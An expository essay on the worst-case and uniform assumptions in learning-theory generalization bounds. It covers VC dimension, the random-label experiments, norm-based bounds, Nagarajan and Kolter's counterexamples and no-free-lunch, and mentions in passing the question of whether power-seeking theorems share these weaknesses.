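# Worst-case and uniform assumptions in learning theory, and whether AI risk theorems share their weakness

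## What learning-theory theorems say and what "for all" covers

Statistical learning theory is the mathematical study of when a rule fitted to known examples will also work on new ones. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis laid its foundations in the late 1960s and early 1970s, and in 1984 Leslie Valiant gave it the form computer scientists call "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning. A typical result is a "for all" statement: for all sources of data and all rules a method could output, performance on new data will be close to performance on the training data, provided there are enough examples.

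These theorems are correct, but they describe modern neural networks poorly. By the time experiments showed in 2016 that ordinary networks can memorize random labels, the guarantees for such networks were usually too weak to rule out any outcome, yet the networks worked. Some arguments about the dangers of advanced AI now also take the form of theorems, above all the power-seeking theorems, which concern what is optimal for an agent under most possible goals. This raises two questions: why learning theory's theorems described trained networks so poorly, and whether the theorems about AI risk leave the same gap between what mathematicians have proved and what training produces. Both answers depend on exactly what a "for all" ranges over, as the simplest theorem in learning theory shows.

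### The learning problem

Suppose a program has to sort images of handwritten digits into low (0 to 4) and high (5 to 9). Training and test images both come from the same probability distribution, called the data distribution, which people know only through samples. The hypothesis class, written $H$, is the set of all functions the learning method could output. For a neural network, these are the functions given by all possible settings of its weights. The method receives $n$ labelled examples and selects one function $h$ from $H$.

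The training error $\hat L(h)$ is the share of those $n$ examples that $h$ gets wrong. The test error $L(h)$ is the probability that $h$ gets a new example wrong. The generalization gap is the difference, $L(h) - \hat L(h)$. (Researchers use the phrase "generalization error" for both the test error and the gap, as Hsu (2020), in *Discussion on generalization and margins*, points out. People care about the test error, while the theorems below limit the gap. A classifier that guesses at random has a gap of about zero and is useless.)

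The results below all assume that the training examples are drawn independently and that new examples come from the same distribution. Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, warns that the results are not valid without these assumptions, and gives the example of a language model that is trained on The Wall Street Journal and then applied to Twitter.

### From one hypothesis to many

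Start with a single hypothesis, chosen before anyone looks at the data. Each training example is then like the toss of a biased coin that comes up "wrong" with probability $L(h)$, and the training error is the average of $n$ tosses. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that such an average falls short of its expected value by $\varepsilon$ or more:

$$P\big(L(h) - \hat L(h) \ge \varepsilon\big) \le e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

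Setting the right-hand side equal to $\delta$ and solving for $\varepsilon$ shows that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the gap is at most $\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/2n}$. For 60,000 examples and $\delta = 0.05$, the bound is 0.005, or half a percentage point.

Nothing so far has involved learning, which means picking the hypothesis after seeing the data. Seldin compares this to choosing an archer for a competition after watching each candidate take one shot. Any given poor archer will probably miss, but if enough poor archers try out, one of them will hit the bullseye by luck and be chosen. A hypothesis that an algorithm picks for its low training error may have been lucky in the same way. *When Is Accuracy Evidence?* (2026) warns that the formula above gives no automatic guarantee when the same sample is used to both fit and test the classifier.

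The standard repair is the union bound, the elementary fact that the chance of at least one of several events is no greater than the sum of their chances. Give each hypothesis its own bad event, namely that its training error understates its test error by $\varepsilon$ or more. There are $|H|$ such events, each with probability at most $e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$, so

$$P\big(\text{some } h \in H \text{ has a gap of at least } \varepsilon\big) \le |H|\, e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

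Set the right-hand side equal to $\delta$ again and take logarithms, which gives $2n\varepsilon^2 = \ln|H| + \ln(1/\delta)$. Hence, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every hypothesis in $H$ satisfies

$$L(h) - \hat L(h) \le \sqrt{\frac{\ln|H| + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

This is uniform convergence, meaning that training error and test error are close for every hypothesis in the class at once. The guarantee therefore holds for whichever hypothesis the algorithm selects, however it selects it. The only new term is $\ln|H|$, which *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes as "the price paid for searching over the class".

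For a class of 1,000 hypotheses, with $n = 60{,}000$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the two logarithms are 6.9 and 3.0. Their sum divided by 120,000 is about 0.00008, and the square root is about 0.009. This is less than double the bound for a single hypothesis fixed in advance. If the selected classifier has a 2% error rate in training, its error rate on new data is at most 2.9%, unless the training sample is a bad one, which has at most a 5% chance of happening.

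A network with one million weights, each stored in 32 bits, has at most $2^{32{,}000{,}000}$ possible settings, so its class is finite. *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) calls this argument the discretization trick. The natural logarithm of $2^{32{,}000{,}000}$ is about 22.2 million. Dividing that by 120,000 and taking the square root shows that the gap is at most 13.6.

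No error rate exceeds 1, so the bound is true but excludes nothing. Theorists call such a bound vacuous. Lowering it to 0.1 would take about 1.1 billion examples, yet networks of this size learn from far fewer. Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, trained a network with 943,000 parameters on 55,000 images for the low-or-high digit task described above. Its error rate was 0.2% in training and 1.8% on test images, a gap of 0.016. The formula, again at 32 bits per weight, gives a bound of about 13.8 on that gap.

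### Infinite classes and the VC dimension

Counting bits is a crude way to measure a class, and it makes the answer depend on the computer. If weights are treated as real numbers, $H$ is infinite and the formula gives no useful bound. Vapnik and Chervonenkis solved this by counting the patterns of labels that the functions produce on a sample, instead of the functions themselves. On $n$ given points, yes-or-no classifiers can produce at most $2^n$ patterns, so even an infinite class divides into finitely many groups of functions that label the sample identically. If the class can produce only a small fraction of those patterns, a version of the union bound works again.

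A class shatters a set of points if, for every possible labelling of those points, some function in the class produces it. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. Petersen and Zech (2024), in *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, give some easy cases:

- Functions that output 1 on an interval of the line and 0 elsewhere have VC dimension 2. With three points, no interval can include the outer two and leave out the middle one.
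- Straight-line boundaries in the plane have VC dimension 3, and flat boundaries in $d$ dimensions have $d+1$.
- The functions that output 1 wherever $\sin(wx) \ge 0$ have a single parameter, $w$, and infinite VC dimension.

The sine example shows that VC dimension and parameter count measure different things, even though they often increase together.

For a class of VC dimension $k$ and a sample of $n$ examples, the gap between training error and true error is at most $\sqrt{2k\ln(en/k)/n} + \sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/2n}$ for every hypothesis at once, with probability at least $1-\delta$. If $k$ is finite, this bound shrinks to zero as the sample grows. A linear classifier on images of 784 pixels has $k = 785$, and with 60,000 examples the bound is about 0.38, which is weak but not vacuous.

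VC bounds are worse for neural networks. *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* (2017) shows that the VC dimension of networks with piecewise-linear units, the common kind, grows roughly as $WL\log W$, where $W$ is the number of weights and $L$ the number of layers. For their 943,000-parameter network, Dziugaite and Roy put the best known upper limit on the VC dimension at 56 million, about a thousand times the number of training images. They also note that 72 units in the first layer are enough to make bounds of this type vacuous on the digit images. That layer alone has 72 × 784 weights, slightly more than the 55,000 examples. The figure of 13.6 was therefore not just an artifact of counting in bits.

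### Three meanings of "uniform"

People use "uniform" for at least three different features of learning-theory theorems, and switching between these meanings causes much confusion.

One is uniformity over hypotheses. The bound has to hold for the member of $H$ whose training error is most misleading, even if no training run would ever find it. *Do we know why deep learning generalizes yet?* gives the example of a class containing a million functions that fit the training set and do well on new data, where a single function that fits and does badly still sets the bound. The derivation above doesn't refer to gradient descent or any other search method. This made the theorem very general and easy to prove, but it is also why the theorem gives no information about which functions a search is likely to find.

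Another is uniformity over data distributions, usually called "distribution-free". Petersen and Zech include it in their definition of a generalization bound. Such a bound can hold even for distributions under which some inputs hardly ever appear in the sample, because errors on those inputs add little to the overall error. They give the example of a coffee drinker who never buys coffee for less than one euro. He learns nothing about cheap coffee, but he is unlikely to misjudge it because he won't be buying any.

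A guarantee this general can understate how fast error falls. Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Universal Learning*, object that the PAC guarantee lets the worst distribution change with the sample size, whereas in practice the distribution stays fixed as the sample grows. A toy calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose a learner chooses between the correct rule and one rival that is wrong on a fraction $p$ of inputs, and picks the rival whenever the rival has made no mistake so far. Its expected error after $n$ examples is $p(1-p)^n$. If $p$ is fixed at 1%, the error falls from 0.0037 at 100 examples to 0.0000004 at 1,000. But if an adversary may choose a new $p$ for each sample size, it will choose about $1/n$, and the error falls only from 0.0037 to 0.00037. The error curve for each fixed $p$ falls exponentially, but the distribution-free theorem describes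 only the upper envelope of these curves, which falls like $1/n$.

Bousquet and colleagues therefore distinguish a "uniform" rate, whose constants are the same for every distribution, from a "universal" rate, which also holds for every distribution but whose constants may depend on it. The two definitions differ only in the order of "for every" and "there exists". The same difference appears in impossibility proofs. *On the Learning Curves of Revenue Maximization* (2026) explains that a uniform lower bound may use a different hard distribution at each sample size, while a universal one needs a single distribution that stays hard as the sample size grows.

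Both of these are worst-case claims. Neither assigns a probability to any hypothesis or to any data distribution.

The remaining meaning of "uniform" is a uniform distribution, or counting measure, which gives every item in a set equal weight. It turns a count into a probability, so if 90% of the functions in a set have some property, a function drawn from the set has it with probability 0.9. This is an average-case claim, and it depends on the assumption that every function is equally likely to be drawn. The power-seeking theorems make claims about "most" goals, which raises the question of whether we can infer anything from such a count about the goals that training produces.

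Seldin's derivation shows that the finite-class bound contains $|H|$ because the proof divides $\delta$, the total accepted chance of failure, equally among the hypotheses. This equal split does not assume that training is equally likely to produce each hypothesis. Seldin calls $\delta$ a confidence budget, and each hypothesis gets $\delta/|H|$. One could divide the budget unequally, provided one does so before seeing the data. The bound would then be tighter for hypotheses with larger shares and looser for the others, but it would hold under any such division.

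### Guarantees and forecasts

Seldin gives an example in which a pessimistic bound seems justified. A university has $2n$ students, and a learner has to predict from a student's ID whether the student's birthday falls on an even or an odd day. The hypothesis class contains every possible assignment of "even" and "odd" to the IDs, $2^{2n}$ in all. After $n$ examples, the learner can match everything it has seen, so its training error is zero. But at least half of the students are new to it, and it can only guess their birthdays, so its test error is at least 1/4. This is consistent with the finite-class formula, which bounds the gap between training and test error at about $\sqrt{\ln 2}$, or 0.83.

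Suppose we change only the label, from the birthday to whether the ID number itself is even. The class still has $2^{2n}$ members and the sample still has $n$ students, so the bound is still 0.83. But a learner that tries short rules before long ones will find the right one after a handful of examples and never make another mistake. The bound is the same for this complete success as for the earlier failure, because the difference between them comes from the data and the learner's inductive bias (its preference for some of the fitting functions over others), and neither appears in the formula.

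A vacuous bound therefore removes one reason for confidence without giving any reason to expect failure. Petersen and Zech stress that the classical analysis consists of upper bounds, so it does not prove that learning is impossible or even impractical for networks with more parameters than examples, though it may suggest that they should not learn.

Learning theory also has lower bounds, which are needed to prove failure. For any class of VC dimension $k$, any learning algorithm and any sample size $n$, there exists a distribution on which, with probability at least 1/64, the algorithm's error exceeds the best in the class by more than $\sqrt{k/320n}$. The theorem does not establish whether that distribution resembles photographs or English text. Dziugaite and Roy conclude from it that when parameters outnumber examples, no account that ignores the data can explain why a network generalizes,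 although the network may still generalize.

A forecast, unlike a theorem, is about the functions that training tends to find on the data people have, and it can turn out wrong. *Do we know why deep learning generalizes yet?* observes that the truth of a generalization bound depends on its proof and that no experiment bears on it. Researchers did not always keep forecasts and bounds apart. When a bound was vacuous, its defenders could still argue that, of two models, the one with the smaller bound should do better on new data, which is a forecast that experiments can test.

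## Generalization bounds and the networks they failed to describe

When a network has more weights than training examples, the classical bounds are usually vacuous, so many people expected such a network to overfit, that is, to match its training data closely and do badly on new data. *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks* (Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky, 2017) describes this expectation as a "classical statistical adage" that models that can fit too much will generalize poorly.

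Theorists advised that a learner with more parameters than data needs regularization, which means any device that steers training away from complicated functions, and they often cited Vapnik's textbook *Statistical Learning Theory* (1998) for this. Weight decay, for example, adds a penalty for large weights. A regularizer in effect replaces the full hypothesis class with a smaller one, for which the bounds may be useful. In 1998, Bartlett also proved a bound for networks with sigmoid units that depends on the size of the weights rather than their number.

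In early 2016, a theorist could still defend the classical account by suggesting that the architecture and the regularizers confined training to a small class of simple functions, and that nobody had yet measured that class correctly.

### Networks that memorize random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested this defence by removing everything there was to learn. They took CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten categories, gave every photograph a random label, and trained standard image classifiers on the result without retuning them. The labels now had nothing to do with the pictures, so no method could expect to do better than 10% on new images. A network confined to simple functions should have failed on the training images too. Instead, the networks fitted them almost perfectly:

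| Network | Weights | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100.0% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Fully connected, 3 hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 100.0% | 10.48% |
| Fully connected, 1 hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

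These figures are for training without weight decay or data augmentation (adding altered copies of the images). On the true labels, all four networks reached 100% training accuracy.

Random labels increased the training time only by a small constant factor. The networks could also fit images made of pure noise. When Zhang and colleagues randomized some of the labels, the networks still fitted every training label, and their test error rose steadily towards 90% as the share of random labels grew. The networks were evidently learning whatever pattern remained and memorizing the random labels.

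The result held at the larger scale of ImageNet, which has 1.28 million training images in 1,000 categories. On random labels, the Inception V3 network reached 95.2% training accuracy, and it still reached 91.2% with weight decay and dropout (randomly switching off units during training). Among the smaller networks, only AlexNet with weight decay failed to converge on random labels.

Regularizers did help on the true labels. Removing them lowered test accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about 3 points for Inception and about 5 for AlexNet. On ImageNet, accuracy fell 18 points, from 77.8% to 59.8%, a large drop but still far above the 0.1% expected from guessing. Data augmentation alone raised it back to 73.0%. Regularization therefore improved networks that already generalized, and it can't be the main reason they generalized at all.

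Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network with only $2n + d$ weights can memorize any labels on $n$ examples with $d$ input values each. For CIFAR-10 images cropped to 28 × 28 pixels in three colours, that is 102,352 weights. The smallest network in the table has almost twelve times as many.

### Why measures of the class or the algorithm fail

The experiment shows that a whole family of bounds is too loose for networks trained on true labels. Suppose a theorem gives an upper limit on the generalization gap that holds for every data distribution and depends only on the hypothesis class, the training algorithm and the number of examples. On random labels, Inception had a training error of zero and a test error of about 90%, a gap of about 0.90, so the limit cannot be lower than that. (A high-probability bound allows rare exceptions, but all four networks produced this gap.)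 Restoring the true labels changes nothing in the formula, so the limit is still at least about 0.90, while the actual gap is 0.14.

The VC dimension belongs to this family because it depends only on the class. Rademacher complexity, another standard measure, essentially does too, since it depends on the class and the training inputs but not on their true labels. To compute it, one labels each input +1 or −1 by coin toss, finds the function in the class that agrees best with those labels, and averages this agreement over many rounds of tossing. If a class can fit any such labels, its Rademacher complexity is 1, the maximum, and the bound is vacuous. Zhang and colleagues had more or less run this calculation as an experiment.

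Uniform stability is a property of the algorithm rather than the class. It measures how much replacing one training example can change the loss on any input. But it takes the worst case over all training sets, including randomly labelled ones, so it is also the same for both experiments.

The argument doesn't apply to bounds whose value depends on which function training produced. The networks trained on true and on random labels had the same architecture but different weights, and some property of those weights might distinguish the network that had memorized.

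### Bounds that depend on the trained weights

Several groups looked for such a property. In *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning*, Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2017) compared candidates including the norms (sizes) of the weights and sharpness, which is how much perturbing the weights raises the training error. They concluded that sharpness alone is not enough, but that PAC-Bayes analysis, which bounds the average error of a randomized network, can combine it with the norms into a suitable measure.

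The bound of Bartlett and colleagues uses norms and margins. The margin on an example is the network's output for the correct label minus its highest output for any other label, so it records how confidently the network is right. The spectral norm of a layer is the most that the layer's weights can stretch an input. If one multiplies the spectral norms of all the layers together, the product limits how fast the network's output can change as its input changes, at least for the usual kinds of unit. Leaving out constants, logarithms and a small term for the confidence level, the bound is

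$$L(h) \;\le\; \hat L_\gamma(h) \;+\; \frac{B\,R(h)}{\gamma\sqrt{n}}.$$

Here $\hat L_\gamma(h)$ is the share of training examples with a margin of $\gamma$ or less, $B$ is the typical length of an input, and $R(h)$ is the product of the spectral norms times a correction for how far the weights lie from a reference point chosen in advance. The number of weights appears only inside a logarithm.

The bound has to include both the norms and the margin. If we multiply the last layer's weights by ten, every margin grows tenfold but no classification changes. Scaling up the weights could therefore make a bound that divided by $\gamma$ alone arbitrarily small, which is why *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) treats normalizing the margin as critical for a valid bound.

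This is still a distribution-free uniform convergence bound, but the limit is now lower for some networks than for others. The worst case therefore ranges only over networks with similar norms and margins.

At first, the bound tracked generalization rather well. Bartlett and colleagues trained AlexNet on CIFAR-10 with true and with random labels, and found that the product of spectral norms rose and fell with the generalization gap, while the ordinary length of the weight vector did not. The product kept growing after the gap had levelled off, but dividing by the margin removed that growth. The normalized margins also indicated that MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, was easier than CIFAR-10, and that CIFAR-100, which has the same kind of images in 100 categories, was about as hard as CIFAR-10 with random labels. The network's test error on CIFAR-100 was indeed large. Bartlett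 and colleagues used the bound to order cases by comparing whole distributions of margins, not to produce a single guaranteed error rate.

Zhang and colleagues had already found that a smaller norm does not always mean a lower test error. They fitted MNIST exactly with a kernel method, which is a linear model on transformed inputs, and chose the solution with the smallest norm. That solution had a norm of about 220 and a test error of 1.2%. A preprocessing step raised the norm to 390 but lowered the test error to 0.6%.

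### Bounds that grow with more data

By 2019 there were many bounds of this kind, with different strengths. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, listed what a full explanation would need. The bound should be small, vary with width and depth as the real gap does, apply to the network that SGD actually produced, and increase with the share of random labels. No known bound met all four conditions. They added that the bound should also shrink as the training set grows, at the same rate as the error, a condition that researchers had largely overlooked.

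To test this, they trained fully connected networks on MNIST, with depth 5 and 1,024 units per layer, using SGD on one example at a time. They stopped when 99% of the training examples had a margin of at least 10, so that networks trained on different amounts of data would be comparable. As the number of training examples $n$ grew, the test error fell in proportion to $n^{-0.43}$, but the bounds of Bartlett and colleagues, and a related one by Neyshabur and co-authors, rose at least as fast as $n^{0.68}$. With ten times as much data, the error falls to about 37% of its old value while the bounds become at least 4.8 times as large.

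This happens because the numerators of these bounds also grow with $n$. All the bounds divide by $\sqrt n$, but the product of spectral norms grew roughly in proportion to $n$, and the distance of the weights from their starting point grew at least as fast as $n^{0.4}$. The old bounds based on counting parameters are far too large, but they do shrink like $1/\sqrt n$. Theorists had replaced the parameter count with norms, which themselves depend on the amount of data.

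How badly the bounds behave depends on the settings:

| Setting | Bounds change as | Test error changes as |
|---|---|---|
| Depth 5, width 1,024, one example per step | $n^{0.68}$ | $n^{-0.43}$ |
| One hidden layer of 50,000 units | $n^{-0.066}$ | $n^{-0.35}$ |
| 32 examples per step | $n^{-0.23}$ | $n^{-0.44}$ |

At widths of 128 and 2,000 the bounds rose even faster, as $n^{0.94}$ and $n^{0.79}$. Norm bounds do not always grow with data, however. With batches of 32 examples they fell, though with an exponent only about half that of the error. When the training set was held at 16,384 examples, smaller batches gave slightly lower test error but bounds about a hundred times larger.

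Nagarajan and Kolter asked whether any uniform bound could work, even with the best choice of class, rather than blaming the particular norms and looking for better ones.

### A classifier that generalizes without uniform convergence

They answered with an example simple enough to work through by hand. Each input has a signal part and a noise part. The signal part $x_1$ has a few coordinates and equals $2yu$, where $y$ is the label, +1 or −1, and $u$ is a fixed vector of length $1/\sqrt n$. The noise part $x_2$ has $D$ coordinates, with $D$ much larger than $n$. Each coordinate is drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance $32/D$, so the squared length of $x_2$ is close to 32. The noise parts of two different inputs are nearly perpendicular, because random vectors in high dimensions tend to be.

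The learner is a linear classifier, $h(x) = w_1\cdot x_1 + w_2\cdot x_2$, which predicts the sign of $h(x)$. Its weights start at zero, and for each training example it takes one gradient step of size 1 to increase $y\,h(x)$. Each step adds $yx$ to the weights, so after $n$ examples

$$w_1 = 2nu, \qquad w_2 = \sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i\, x_2^{(i)}.$$

The signal weights point in the right direction, and the noise weights are the sum of the noise in the training set. The classifier is right whenever $y\,h(x)$ is positive, which must be checked for three kinds of input.

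- On a new input, the signal contributes $2nu\cdot 2u = 4n\|u\|^2 = 4$. The new noise is unrelated to the stored noise, so it contributes a random amount with mean 0 and standard deviation $32\sqrt{n/D}$. If $D = 1{,}000n$, that is about 1, and the classifier goes wrong on fewer than one input in 10,000.
- On a training input, the stored total includes that input's own noise, which adds about 32. The score is about 36, and the training error is zero.
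- On a training input with its noise reversed, from $x_2$ to $-x_2$, the same term counts against the classifier. The score is about $4 - 32 = -28$, so the classifier gets every such input wrong.

Let $S$ be the training set, $h_S$ the classifier it produces, and $S'$ the same training set with all the noise reversed. The classifier $h_S$ has a test error of at most a tiny $\varepsilon$, but an error of 100% on $S'$. The noise comes from a symmetric normal distribution, so $S'$ is exactly as likely a sample as $S$.

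To get the tightest possible uniform bound, we may discard any collection of samples whose total probability is at most $\delta$, and then every function that this learner doesn't output on one of the remaining samples. Discarding more functions would leave out some that the learner might produce. The bound is then the largest difference between test error and sample error over all pairings of a remaining function with a remaining sample.

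Draw $S$ at random. Four things could spoil the argument. $S$ might be among the discarded samples, $S'$ might be among them, or $h_S$ might have a test error above $\varepsilon$, and each of these has probability at most $\delta$. Or $h_S$ might get part of $S'$ right, which has probability at most $2\delta/3$. The four probabilities add up to less than $4\delta$, so if $\delta$ is at most 1/4 there must be some $S$ for which none of this happens. For that $S$, both $h_S$ and $S'$ have survived the pruning, and the bound has to cover the two together:

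$$\text{bound} \;\ge\; \big|L(h_S) - \hat L_{S'}(h_S)\big| \;\ge\; 1 - \varepsilon.$$

Here the uniform convergence bound is nearly vacuous even after one prunes the class until every remaining function has a test error below $\varepsilon$. The usual complaint, that the class contains some terrible function that training would never find, therefore doesn't explain the failure. The bound fails because it has to hold for every pairing of a function with a sample, including a classifier with the mirror image of its own training set. Discarding the mirror images doesn't help, because each classifier has a different one and together they make up nearly all possible samples.

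The example also shows how norms can grow while the error stays low. The squared length of the weight vector is about $4n + 32n$, so its length is about $6\sqrt n$. With a margin of 36 and inputs of length 5.7, the standard norm bound is $5.7 \times 6\sqrt n/(36\sqrt n)$, or about 0.94 before constants, however many training examples there are. Each new training example adds noise to the weights, which makes the bound worse but barely changes predictions on fresh inputs.

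The example is extreme. The theorem's constants are more conservative than the arithmetic above, and for 1,000 examples at $\delta = 0.05$ the theorem requires more than 13 million noise coordinates. Nagarajan and Kolter proved the same result for an infinitely wide network with exponential units, where the number of noise coordinates needs to grow only logarithmically with $n$, but gradient descent trains only the last layer of that network.

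### Two spheres and a trained network

Nagarajan and Kolter's third case is an experiment with an ordinary network and no separate noise coordinates. The inputs lie on two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.1, and the task is to tell which sphere a point is on. They used SGD to train a two-layer network with 100,000 hidden units on training sets of about 4,000 to 65,000 points. The test error fell roughly as $n^{-0.5}$, where $n$ is the number of training points.

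They then moved every training point straight across to the other sphere and changed its label to match. The network misclassified all of these points, even when there were about 60,000 of them. The new set is again just as probable as the original training set, so the earlier proof still applies and the tightest uniform bound is nearly vacuous.

Two-dimensional slices through the input space show why. Near a training point, the network's decision boundary bulges far enough to include the neighbouring patch of the other sphere, but near a fresh random point it mostly runs between the spheres, as it should. Nagarajan and Kolter conjecture that this is typical of large networks, and that SGD finds functions that are simple on a large scale but full of tiny fluctuations around the training data. The fluctuations occupy so little of the input space that new examples rarely land in them.

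The experiment is sensitive to its settings. When the outer sphere had radius 2 instead of 1.1, the network made no errors on the test points or the moved points, and the proof no longer applied. When there were too many training points for the size of the network, it also misclassified fewer of the moved points. Nagarajan and Kolter argue informally, without a proof, that uniform convergence would still fail for the wider spheres if the bound had to hold for a range of similar distributions, as bounds in practice do.

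### What the theorem leaves open

In both examples, the function that breaks the bound has a low test error and a high error on the sample, which is the reverse of overfitting. Someone who wants to know whether a network will do well on new data only needs a limit on how far the test error can exceed the training error. A bound that gives only this limit is called one-sided, and Nagarajan and Kolter state that their result would not apply to it.

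*On Uniform Convergence and Low-Norm Interpolation Learning* (2020) calls a function with low test error and high training error "not a particularly concerning failure mode". After the pruning described above, every remaining function has a test error of at most $\varepsilon$, so its test error cannot exceed its error on any sample by more than $\varepsilon$. A good one-sided bound therefore exists automatically, and the 2019 method can never rule one out.

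This defense is partly circular, since pruning the class that way requires already knowing the test errors. Nagarajan and Kolter also reply that the techniques researchers use in practice are two-sided. They show that even the PAC-Bayes bounds for deterministic networks, which researchers usually write in one-sided form, cannot be smaller than the two-sided quantity in their theorem. A useful one-sided bound would need a different kind of proof.

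*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) settles a conjecture from the 2020 paper about linear regression with a few strong features and a vast number of very weak ones. The learner picks the shortest weight vector that fits the data exactly, and learning succeeds. But among all weight vectors no longer than the chosen one, the largest excess of test error over training error grows without limit. So one-sided uniform convergence fails too, at least for the class that a norm bound would naturally use. A narrower class, fitted more closely to the learner, could still work.

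Nagarajan and Kolter name some other limits of their result. It does not rule out uniform bounds for networks trained with explicit regularization such as weight decay, and it does not apply to methods outside uniform convergence, such as weaker forms of stability. A bound may also work for a modified network. In the linear example, setting the noise weights to zero gives a classifier with very few parameters and a good bound, but the theorem shows that this bound cannot extend to the original classifier.

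The theorem proves that learning problems of this kind exist, but not that classifying photographs is one of them. Later summaries sometimes overlook this. *A Survey on Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds* (2026) credits Nagarajan and Kolter with a proof that any uniform bound over a fixed set must be vacuous in deep learning, because such sets contain models that memorize noise. That reasoning is closer to Zhang and colleagues' paper. Nagarajan and Kolter's 2019 proof concerns specific constructed problems, and the functions it uses all generalize well.

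### Later tests of norm-based measures

Researchers have also tested norm-based and similar measures purely as predictors of which network will generalize better. In the large comparisons run since 2019, no single measure has succeeded under every change to training.

Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, tested how stable the measures are. They trained ResNet-50, a standard image network, on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, and computed the path norm, which adds up the products of weights along every route from input to output. Many regard it as the best of the norm measures. With SGD (using momentum), it started near 100,000 and fell steadily as the training set grew. With Adam, another common optimizer, at the same learning rate, it was around 0.1 and showed no consistent trend. When they cut Adam's learning rate to a tenth, it started between 100,000 and a million and then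 dropped by a factor of about 10,000. The test error barely changed throughout.

They also proved that for networks with normalization layers, which cancel out the scale of the weights, one can adjust the training schedule so that the weights grow enormously while the network computes exactly the same function at every step as it would under the original schedule. Any measure based on the raw size of the weights then grows without any change in the predictions.

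The optimizer affects which function training finds, so a measure can reasonably be expected to respond to it, and Zhang and Louis accept this. They object to large changes in a measure when the test error stays the same. They also found that measures based on simple parameter counts are stable, but a parameter count is the same for true and random labels, so stability alone is of little use.

Ebtekar and colleagues raise a more basic doubt about norms as an explanation. Adding the same fixed function to every member of a hypothesis class doesn't change its Rademacher complexity, which depends on how large the class is but not on where it lies. So the set of all linear functions whose weights lie within a given distance of zero is exactly as complex as the set within the same distance of any other point, even one that gives absurd answers. A norm bound centred on zero can be true and even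 useful, but the preference for small weights comes from whoever chose the centre, and the bound does not explain why small weights should suit real photographs.

Opinion in 2026 is still largely negative about the older bounds. *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning* (2026) describes uniform-convergence bounds, including norm-based ones, as "vacuous at practical scale". A 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*, partly retracts its author's earlier scepticism about deep learning theory in general. The post gives more credit to newer work on very wide networks, which has led to a practical method for carrying training settings over from small networks to large ones, but it adds that this work addresses different questions. It maintains that the results of the 2016 and 2019 papers, both of which its author had written about on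 the forum, "remain genuinely damning" for the uniform-convergence and PAC-Bayes approaches.

Ebtekar and colleagues are more guarded. They cite serious negative results, including those of Zhang and colleagues and of Nagarajan and Kolter, and "some positive indications", starting with Dziugaite and Roy's non-vacuous bound of 2017. They think it is still unclear whether explanations of this type apply to the networks people use.

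## Other cases: no free lunch, hardness of training and changes in the data

If generalization bounds misled people because they cover every case at once, other theorems of the same kind in learning theory should have misled them too. The no-free-lunch theorem, a proof that training tiny networks is intractable, and the bounds for data that change after training all led people to expect more trouble than trained networks usually had. Lower bounds for learning parities, however, correctly predicted trouble.

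### No free lunch

Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, counted only errors on inputs outside the training set. If the labels are yes or no, and every possible labeling of the unseen inputs is equally likely, then every learner averages 50% accuracy on those inputs.

A learner sees the labels 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 for the first five of eight inputs, numbered 0 to 7. It continues the alternation and predicts 1, 0, 1 for inputs 5, 6 and 7. A contrary learner predicts 0, 1, 0. The three unseen inputs have $2^3 = 8$ possible labelings, all consistent with the five examples. The first learner gets three labels right under one labeling, two right under three labelings, one right under another three, and none right under the remaining one. That is 12 correct predictions out of 24, and the contrary learner also gets 12. No other rule does better, because each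 unseen input is labeled 0 in four of the eight labelings and 1 in the other four.

Cross-validation, the standard practice of choosing the method that does best on held-out data, therefore has no advantage here over "anti-cross-validation", which chooses the method that does worst. This equivalence depends on how predictions are scored. In a working paper, Wolpert notes that some learners are better than others under squared error. For example, a learner that answers 0.5 on every unseen input has an average loss of 0.25, while one that always answers 0 or 1 averages 0.5.

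Wolpert also concluded that a low training error, a small VC dimension and a large training set do not together make a low error on unseen inputs probable. This is compatible with the VC bounds, which limit how often a learner will fit the data well and then do badly on unseen inputs. Wolpert's result is about the error to expect once the learner has fit the data. Suppose the hypothesis class contains only the alternating pattern and its reverse, and the labels are coin tosses, so that all labelings are equally likely. One of the two patterns fits all the labels with probability 2/32 for five examples and $2/2^{50}$ for 50, so a fit is rare, but if one occurs, the unseen labels are still coin tosses. Anyone who saw a class of two functions fit 50 labels would decide that the labels were not coin tosses, but averaging uniformly over all labelings assumes in advance that they are.

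Wolpert's own reading was fairly modest. He argued in an earlier paper, *On the Connection between In-sample Testing and Generalization Error*, that anyone who uses a method such as back-propagation (the usual way of computing gradients in a network) is implicitly making an assumption about the physical universe. According to *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023), researchers regularly cite no-free-lunch theorems for a stronger claim, that each kind of problem needs its own specially designed learner. In practice, however, a single architecture, the transformer, has replaced many specialized methods for text, images and tables.

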